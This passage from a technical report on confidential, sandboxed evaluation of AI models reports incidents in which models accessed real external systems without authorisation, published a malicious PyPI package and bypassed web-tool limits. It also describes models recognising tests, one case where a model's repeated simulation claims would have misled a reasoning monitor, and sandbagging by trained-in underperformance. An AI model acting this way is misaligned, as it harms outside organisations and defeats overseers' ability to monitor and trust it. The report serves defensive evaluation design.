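Before step 3, the harness checks that the tool exists and that the test allows it, and it can also screen the command. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In an enclave, the alert could be a fixed code in the results, so that it doesn't give a dishonest harness another way to send out data.

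In step 4, the harness receives text that the model may have written. UK AISI warns that agents might one day reach Inspect from inside the sandbox through injection attacks, in which a program mistakenly runs malicious text as code. The harness should therefore cut the text to a fixed length and copy it into the conversation without executing it.

Agent tests need much more generous limits on the query interface. If a run has 200 tool calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the last prompt is about 200,000 tokens long, or roughly 800 kilobytes. The example interface allowed only 32. If the harness resends the whole conversation every time, the serving code receives

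$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 20.1 \text{ million tokens}.$$

A private prefix cache therefore saves far more work here than in a test made up of unrelated questions.

A guard that releases answers at fixed ten-second intervals would add five seconds to each call on average, or about 17 minutes to the whole run. That small delay is worth accepting to hide the owner's timing. But some agent runs last more than a day, so the 24-hour limit in the example launch policy may be too short.

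Letting the evaluator read the transcript is a bigger problem. The parties can't fix the prompts in advance, because each one depends on what the tools returned. At 17 bits per token, a transcript of 200,000 tokens could carry 425 kilobytes out of the enclave, compared with 125 bytes for 100 scores. The owner may accept this if the harness receives only text from the model, but if the harness also reads activations, the evaluator may have to accept scores alone.

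### Virtual machines inside a confidential VM

On an ordinary server, the evaluator could give each target its own virtual machine. This generally does not work inside a confidential VM. A hypervisor needs the processor's virtualisation features, and AMD's SEV-SNP does not make them available to software inside the VM. Intel's TD partitioning allows up to three inner VMs, which is too few for a network of twenty targets. The evaluator has several other options:

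| Option | How it separates the tools | Does it work inside a confidential VM? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | A program outside the Linux kernel handles most of the requests that the tools make to it | Yes | Slower access to files and networks; some Linux programs fail and Windows does not run |
| Kata Containers | A small VM surrounds each group of containers | Not normally, but it can ask a cloud service for separate VMs | Each separate VM needs its own attestation |
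| MicroVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker | A minimal VM starts in a fraction of a second | Not normally | It needs the same processor features as a full VM |
| Software emulation | A program imitates a whole processor | Yes | Often ten or more times slower |
| One confidential VM per target | The hardware protects each target separately | It runs beside the others, not inside them | The host can see how many targets there are and when they communicate |

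gVisor in a single confidential VM is probably enough for programming tasks. A test of whether the model can exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel needs a real kernel, because gVisor replaces the part the model is supposed to attack. Separate confidential VMs are better for that test and for imitation networks.

The evaluator could also run the tools on ordinary servers in its own building, where nested virtual machines work normally. This would keep the test secret, but the owner would have no proof that the tools were offline. This proof matters most when the owner has supplied a version of the model without safeguards. A network card under joint control, as in IOValve, could provide it if somebody also checked that the servers had no other connection.

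### Why the tools should be offline

An agent that can search the web may type part of a secret test question into a search engine. This gives the evaluator a reason to keep the agent's tools offline, and events in 2026 gave others a reason to want the same.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, and it describes the real-world impact as minimal.

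Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed in July and September. An assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In the incident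 that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The UK institute, by contrast, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Live internet access was then standard in the institute's cyber tests, but it no longer is.

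A sealed tool compartment would make both problems less likely. The monitor blocks every connection that is not in the launch policy, so forgetting to disconnect something does not leave it online. If the evaluator wants internet access, the policy has to list it, and the owner can refuse to sign. The harness can also try to contact several outside addresses before the parties release their keys, and cancel the test if any address replies.

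Searching for incidents afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that had also been online, including the one that produced the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. It also tested new monitors on the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one kind that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

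Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It adds that a model should behave well even when the isolation fails, which an evaluator may want to test.

### Building a substitute for the internet

**Software packages.** An agent that writes software often needs to install public libraries. The evaluator can put a copy of the library collection, called a *mirror*, in the tool compartment. A full mirror of PyPI is tens of terabytes, so most tests would use a selection. To choose it, the evaluator can practise with a public model, record which packages it requests, and include those and their dependencies. During the real test, the harness should count requests for missing packages. Otherwise, a model that failed because of an incomplete mirror would look less capable than it is.

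The mirror can accept uploads as well as serve downloads. If a model published a malicious package there, the evaluator would have evidence of the behaviour, and only the imitation machines could install the package.

**Websites.** Recorded pages work well for tasks that only involve reading, especially with a local search engine. They do not work for logging in, posting or buying things, because a recording cannot respond to new input. For those tasks, the evaluator can use open-source software to run a working imitation of a shop or forum. Another language model could generate pages for almost any request, but it might change a price between two visits, and it would need its own GPU. Using the owner's model instead would avoid the need for another GPU but would expose much more of the test's design to the owner's code.

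**Name lookup.** Name servers turn a web address into a machine's numerical address. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. A name server inside the tool compartment prevents this, because the name can lead only to the imitation. Evaluators can then use realistic names instead of names ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing and a model would probably recognise. The server must not pass unknown names to the outside, because a lookup can itself carry data. It should also report that misspelt addresses do not exist, because a network where every address works looks fake.

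**Clocks.** A confidential VM normally gets the date from the host or from a server on the internet. In a sealed test, the harness can set the clock to the day the evaluator recorded the websites, so that security certificates in the recordings are still valid and the newest packages in the mirror do not seem out of date. That day should fall after the end of the model's training data, or the training data may include events that have not happened yet in the imitation world. The harness can also stop the clock while the model generates an answer. Otherwise, a 15-minute login might expire only because the guard delayed the model's messages.

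**Filling the environment.** Twenty target machines with 40 gigabytes of data each require an 800-gigabyte upload, which takes nearly two hours at one gigabit per second. If the machines share one 40-gigabyte system and differ by only two gigabytes each, the upload is 80 gigabytes and takes about 11 minutes. The launch policy can include a single hash for all of this data. With a *hash tree*, which combines the hashes of many small blocks into one, the monitor can check each block when a program first reads it instead of reading everything before the test starts.

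Each run should save its changes separately, and the monitor should delete them afterwards. This returns the machines to their original state and prevents the model from leaving notes for its next attempt. The harness can also generate a new flag and new passwords for every run, so an answer from one run is useless in the next.

Making the machines look used takes more work. A real office computer contains old emails, abandoned documents and years of log entries, so a nearly empty one suggests a test. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* reports that teams often rewrite large amounts of set-up code for each new cyber benchmark. The tool standardises that work, which should leave evaluators more time to add these details.

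### What an offline test can still measure

How much a test loses offline depends on the task:

| Task | Substitute | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Programming in an existing project | A package mirror | Little, if the mirror is good |
| Attacking a network | Imitation target machines | Little for the technical steps; there are fewer bystanders and defenders |
| Research on the web | Recorded pages and a local search engine | There is much less irrelevant material to search through |
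| Shopping or filling in forms | Imitation websites | The sites are simpler and more predictable |
| Persuading or hiring people | Another language model plays the people | A great deal, because models may not react as people do |
| Obtaining money or accounts | Imitation banks and companies | A great deal, because real fraud checks are missing |

Testing web research offline can make the result more trustworthy. Answers to public benchmarks leak into papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model can find them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a web research test and decrypted its answers. An offline collection of web pages can leave out every page that discusses the test.

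The harder question is whether a simulated world makes a model more likely to notice that it is being tested. Noticing matters less for tests of ability, as long as the model still tries its best, than for tests of behaviour. Behaviour tests must determine whether models "actually will misbehave", as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* puts it, and Apollo Research's o3 experiment suggests that noticing a test can make a model behave better.

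This problem also occurs with a live connection. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet it saw was a complete replica. Both models had been given a fictional scenario and told they were offline, which may have influenced them more than anything they found online.

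Anthropic later built an offline imitation of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30% figure could overstate how often they would do the same to real systems. It could also reflect a tendency to rationalize continuing, which would be just as dangerous on the real internet. An evaluator cannot tell from the imitation which explanation is correct.

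Anthropic's *resampling* experiments come closer to doing so. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident's transcript, edited the evidence it saw and recorded what it did next. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The original instructions had not stated which systems were in scope, so evaluators should decide whether to measure how well a model obeys a clear limit or how it judges what to do without one.

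Resampling suits a sealed enclave because it needs no live internet. The evaluator can use a detailed transcript from a real system, and the model has to make only the next decision. The harness blocks and records the resulting command. The method is much less useful for measuring ability, because the transcript doesn't contain the output of commands that the original model never tried. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could complete a long attack still has to build an imitation network.

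Evaluators can also check how realistic the imitation is before the test. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier conversation, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. An evaluator could give a public model an equal mix of results from real machines and from the imitation, and ask it which are real. If it were right only about half the time, the imitation would be convincing at least to that model. A more capable model might still notice a difference, so the evaluator should also check the tested model's written reasoning or probe scores for signs of awareness during the real test.

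## What each party must still trust

Isolation can stop the serving code from leaking the evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator must still trust that hidden code to run the right model and return its genuine answers. The owner must trust the evaluator to use its questions for the agreed purpose. Both must trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### How confined code could falsify a test

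Serving code that cannot send anything out can still change what the evaluator measures. It could answer with a smaller or more cautious model than the one the owner sells. It could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, such as "refuse anything about viruses", or run the right model and edit its answers. It could also limit these changes to when it detects the test, for example from the way the harness words multiple-choice questions, which would make them harder to notice.

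*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model cannot detect a 7-billion-parameter substitute from its answers alone if the smaller model happens to answer that customer's questions well.

Honest mistakes can distort a test too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also reports large differences between companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some scored only 61% to 72% for how closely the model's tool use matched a reference version.

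### Hashes and comparisons with the public service

The launch policy contains a hash of the weights. The hash determines which file the serving code receives, but if that code is hidden, it can load the file and then ignore it.

The owner might also hash one version of the weights and run another. Companies often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. If quantising the same weights twice gives identical files, a checker can repeat the process and compare hashes. Otherwise, the checker has to allow for small differences. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) finds that tampering can then go unnoticed if it affects less than 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights in one 4-bit format. The parties can avoid the problem by hashing the exact file that the GPUs will use.

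Comparing the enclave's answers with those of the public service can help establish whether the tested model is the one that customers use. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model several tasks and a set of tools, and uses the model's choices as a fingerprint. The method correctly rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested. But *CertClaim* (2026) objects that an honest company may alter these choices by changing the model's standing instructions or sampling settings.

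A dishonest company can also use another model to answer only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard case because most answers remain genuine. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise describes output-only checks as weak against realistic substitution.

The evaluator cannot send its secret questions to the public service, so hidden code could use the right model for the comparison questions and another for the secret ones. The comparison is therefore mainly useful for finding accidental differences, and the evaluator should choose public questions that closely resemble the secret ones.

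### Replaying the answers

A stronger check runs the secret prompts again on a trusted reference program with the same weights. After the test, the monitor could shut down the serving code, reset the GPUs and start the reference program in the same confined compartment. The guard's log already contains hashes of the original answers, so nobody can change them once the check begins.

The two programs may give slightly different results even if nobody is cheating, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1, for a total of 1,001. GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many prompts they are processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters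 and got 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. To choose the next token, serving software commonly adds random noise to each token's logit and takes the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. A shared random seed gives both programs the same noise. If the reference program chooses token $\hat t$ and the serving code returned token $t^*$, the method scores the difference as

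$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

The score is zero if the tokens match. If the reference totals are 7.32 for "yes" and 7.31 for "no", an answer of "no" could easily come from rounding. If they are 7.32 and 2.10, the serving code probably did something else. The example query interface already sends a seed with each prompt, so the check would need no new field.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on three models of at most 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy quantised to 4 bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and when the basic method allowed for different GPUs, it struggled to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model.

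Comparing compressed activations can detect 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens. However, someone could write a false answer and run the right model over it to produce matching activations, so a match does not prove that the model generated the answer. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to detecting edited answers.

A model can often read a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one, because it processes all the tokens together. Replaying a whole test may therefore be practical, which is useful because spot checks can miss rare changes. If the serving code altered 100 answers out of 10,000, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the code altered only three, the chance would be about 14%.

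*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an exact match is often possible. Repeated runs gave identical results when the GPU type, weights, software, arrangement of GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions came from kernels in which parallel calculations add to one number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces GPU arithmetic on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

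Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of catching someone who misreports 0.1% of a very large number of records. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, doing this in a day might take 30 or more ordinary processors.

Exact replay requires the checker to reproduce the owner's kernels, which is a drawback if they are secret. Token-DiFR can use a simpler reference program that leaves them out. That program would still reveal the model's architecture, so a trusted third party, not the evaluator, should read it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that verification code does not have to be highly optimised. A trusted rebuilder could examine such a program much more easily than a whole commercial serving stack.

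Jin and colleagues built AFTune to check fine-tuning, but it can also check answers one block of layers at a time if the reference program would not fit in the enclave's memory. Someone still has to read the code for those layers.

A *zero-knowledge proof* could show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. For another, they give an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

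Replay cannot detect dishonest behaviour contained in the model's weights. If the owner trained the model to recognise a style of test and underperform on it, the reference program would reproduce the same misleading answers. The evaluator would have to look for this with fine-tuning or activation probes.

### What the owner cannot see

An owner can monitor its public service for customers trying to copy the model or defeat its safeguards, but it cannot do this if the evaluator's prompts are secret. A harness allowed 10,000 prompts could use half for the agreed test and half to search for a way around the safeguards. It could then hide a short prompt that works in the scores it reports, even if they take up only 125 bytes.

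The parties can reduce this risk by fixing the prompts in advance and letting a trusted third party examine them. If that would expose too much of the test, the evaluator could put an encrypted copy in escrow instead.

The owner also has to trust the scoring. A bug might make the harness count every refusal as a dangerous answer, and a dishonest evaluator could do the same deliberately. The third party could rescore a sample of answers with separate code.

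A flaw in the shared monitor could give the harness access to the weights. Both parties can read the monitor's code, but careful readers still miss bugs. A smaller monitor is easier to check and perhaps to prove correct. If the harness runs on a separate machine, one faulty monitor does not immediately give the harness access to the owner's memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) separates *systemic* risks, which come from the underlying technology, from *introduced* risks, which come from the way somebody builds a particular system:

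| Source of risk | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Underlying technology | Flaws in the enclave or GPU protection; tampering in the supply chain; broken or misused cryptography |
| The running service | Starting the wrong enclave or leaving it in debug mode; bugs in its code; intercepted traffic; excessive permissions; unsafe loading of data onto the GPU |
| Delivery of the model | Weak control of decryption keys; permissions left in place for old enclaves; keys held by the wrong party; excessive reuse of keys; theft of the encrypted weights |
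| Development and building | Compromised computers or tools; one party building a program that the others cannot verify |

If someone discovers a flaw in version 1 of the monitor and the parties move to version 2, the owner must remove version 1's measurement from the list its key server accepts. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old monitor, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The owner should also keep control of the key server, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules cannot fully protect a key from whoever hosts it.

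They also want every party to be able to audit the enclave program's source code. With compartments, only the shared code has to be open to every party, but that code adds new places where developers can make mistakes.

### Attacks on the chips

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave provides strong protection if the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude. They acknowledge that customers must trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed source. They think this risk is limited because every customer gets the same firmware and a machine cannot misreport its firmware version, which helps determine the key that signs the attestation report.

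AMD does this by repeatedly hashing a secret in the chip. For example, version 1 of the firmware might receive the result after 255 hashes, and version 2 the result after 254. Hashing cannot be reversed, so version 1 cannot calculate version 2's key.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) defeated this protection on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. They used the MilanLaunchy attack to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then used BadFuse to extract the original secret, which let them forge a report for any firmware version. An attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but not physical access. Evaluators and owners can protect themselves by refusing reports from Milan processors.

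The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) requires physical access but works on newer machines. Chuang and colleagues built a device that observes traffic to a server's memory. Intel and AMD encrypt that memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produce the same encrypted bytes, and an observer can learn something from repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract Intel's attestation keys from a fully updated TDX machine and a program's signing keys from an AMD confidential VM.

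Researchers with Intel's keys could make an unprotected program look like a genuine confidential VM. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check using a report from another computer. In an evaluation, the model owner and the evaluator could verify everything correctly and still send their decryption keys to an attacker.

| Attack | What it affects | What the attacker needs | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
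| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Enclaves on machines with older DDR4 memory | Physical access and a device between the processor and memory | Physical attacks are outside the protection they promise |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and checks on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Physical access, control of the host's kernel and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel and AMD say it is out of scope |
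| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD acknowledged MilanLaunchy and issued a security brief |

SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail, unlike WireTap and Battering RAM, can attack DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on current processors.

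Guarding one data centre is not enough, because an attacker could extract a key from a machine elsewhere and use it to forge a report. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to verify which data centre a confidential VM is running in.

Software attacks by the host also remain a concern. *Proof of Cloud* lists TDXploit, which attacks TDX using cache attacks and single-stepping (interrupting a program after each instruction to observe it more precisely), and Heracles, which attacks SEV-SNP by choosing some of the data that the machine encrypts. The blog Unmitigated Risk records HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory, and a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let attackers load malicious microcode on AMD processors.

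Program code can leak as well as data. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) describes how to recover WebAssembly code from memory-address information that SEV-SNP exposes. This is a particular concern for a system that uses WebAssembly to separate two parties' secret programs.

If the two compartments share a machine, they can leak information to each other through a shared cache. One program can fill the cache, wait, and measure which of its entries the other has displaced. A dishonest model owner might use this to learn part of an answer key and improve the model's score, without the serving code sending anything outside the enclave. Running the compartments on separate machines removes the shared cache. If that is impractical, the harness can save the model's answers and decrypt the answer key only after the serving code has shut down.

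### The French agency's judgement

In October 2025, ANSSI concluded that confidential computing "is not secure enough" against a hostile administrator carrying out a targeted attack. The agency considered four kinds of attacker: another customer on the machine, an administrator, someone with physical access, and someone in the manufacturer's supply chain. Chip makers exclude the last two from the protection they promise. They also do not claim to prevent several side channels, including those that use caches, performance counters or patterns of memory access.

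ANSSI also found that customers could not verify every stage of a confidential VM's start-up on the cloud services then available. The cloud company often supplies the first firmware, and sometimes a virtual TPM whose source code nobody outside the company can read. No Common Criteria protection profile covered this kind of remote execution.

The agency still recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder. A customer who fears its cloud company should choose another one or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. This standard seems right for a weapons test or an unreleased frontier model. For an ordinary benchmark, an enclave in a commercial cloud is a clear improvement on sending the questions to the model owner's servers.

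Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper supports caution with the most dangerous models. It cites a report by the think tank RAND, whose two highest security levels for model weights call for enclaves protected against physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not promise that protection.

### When the owner also runs the cloud

If the model owner also operates the host, the serving code can be written to leak data from the enclave through signals the owner can observe, such as patterns of memory access, pauses, or changes in power use. Most enclave research assumes instead that the program inside is designed to keep its data secret from the host.

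A side channel is much easier to exploit when the serving code is written to leak secrets through it, because the code can produce clear patterns. Someone spying on an honest program has to infer its secrets from accidental ones.

In the Gemini pilots, Google both owned the model and hosted the enclave, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to abuse that position, and to trust code they could not read. Google could not simply forge Intel's signature, because Intel made the processor, but it would not need Intel's help for an attack that used signals visible to the host.

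There is no evidence that Google did this. An attack would probably need help from several employees, and its discovery could damage Google's whole cloud business. The secret questions in a small pilot would hardly be worth that risk, but a government test that could delay the release of a major model would create a stronger incentive.

Accidental weaknesses also matter. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute service and found timing side channels in a component meant to hide users' IP addresses. The pilots used a different system, but the finding shows why an outside review should include what the host can observe.

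At a neutral site, an independent company would operate the machine and withhold its timing and power records from the model owner. The evaluator could choose a verifier that did not belong to the model owner, and both parties could approve the particular processors and inspect the building's security. That company should also buy the hardware, so that neither party could tamper with it before delivery.

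The main disadvantage is that the owner has to send its weights to someone else's data centre. An employee there could attempt a physical attack such as TEE.fail, or a government could order the operator to cooperate. An owner that already rents servers from another company might accept this more readily than Google, which can keep Gemini in its own data centres. Dedicated machines, with guards and cameras that both parties can check, would reduce the risk but cost more.

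### Remaining risks

The table assumes that the monitor and guards work as intended, except where it lists a flaw in them.

| Threat | Who bears it | What the split removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code leaks the prompts | Evaluator | Ordinary network, disk and log access | Covert channels |
| Serving code uses another model or edits answers | Evaluator | Nothing | Trust in hidden code, unless someone replays the answers on a trusted program |
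| The model itself recognises the test | Evaluator | Easy access to the questions for training | Recognition of the test's style or subject |
| Harness steals the weights | Owner | Direct access to the weights | Small leaks through permitted answers and results |
| Harness misuses its queries | Owner | Nothing; secret prompts make misuse harder to notice | Trust in the evaluator or a third-party reader |
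| Harness reports a false score | Owner | Nothing | Trust in the scoring code, unless someone rescores the answers |
| Monitor or guard has a flaw | Both | The need to trust all of the other party's code | Trust in a smaller shared program |
| Chip or firmware has a flaw | Both | Nothing on one machine; separate machines with different chips can limit the damage | Trust in the manufacturers and their updates |
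| Neighbouring code spies through shared hardware | Both | Direct memory access; separate machines also remove shared caches | Side channels if the compartments share a machine |
| Someone attacks the memory physically | Both | Nothing | Trust in the site's operator and in checks on the processor's identity |
| Owner operates the host | Evaluator | Ordinary access to the enclave's memory | Signals visible to the host, and the owner's physical access |
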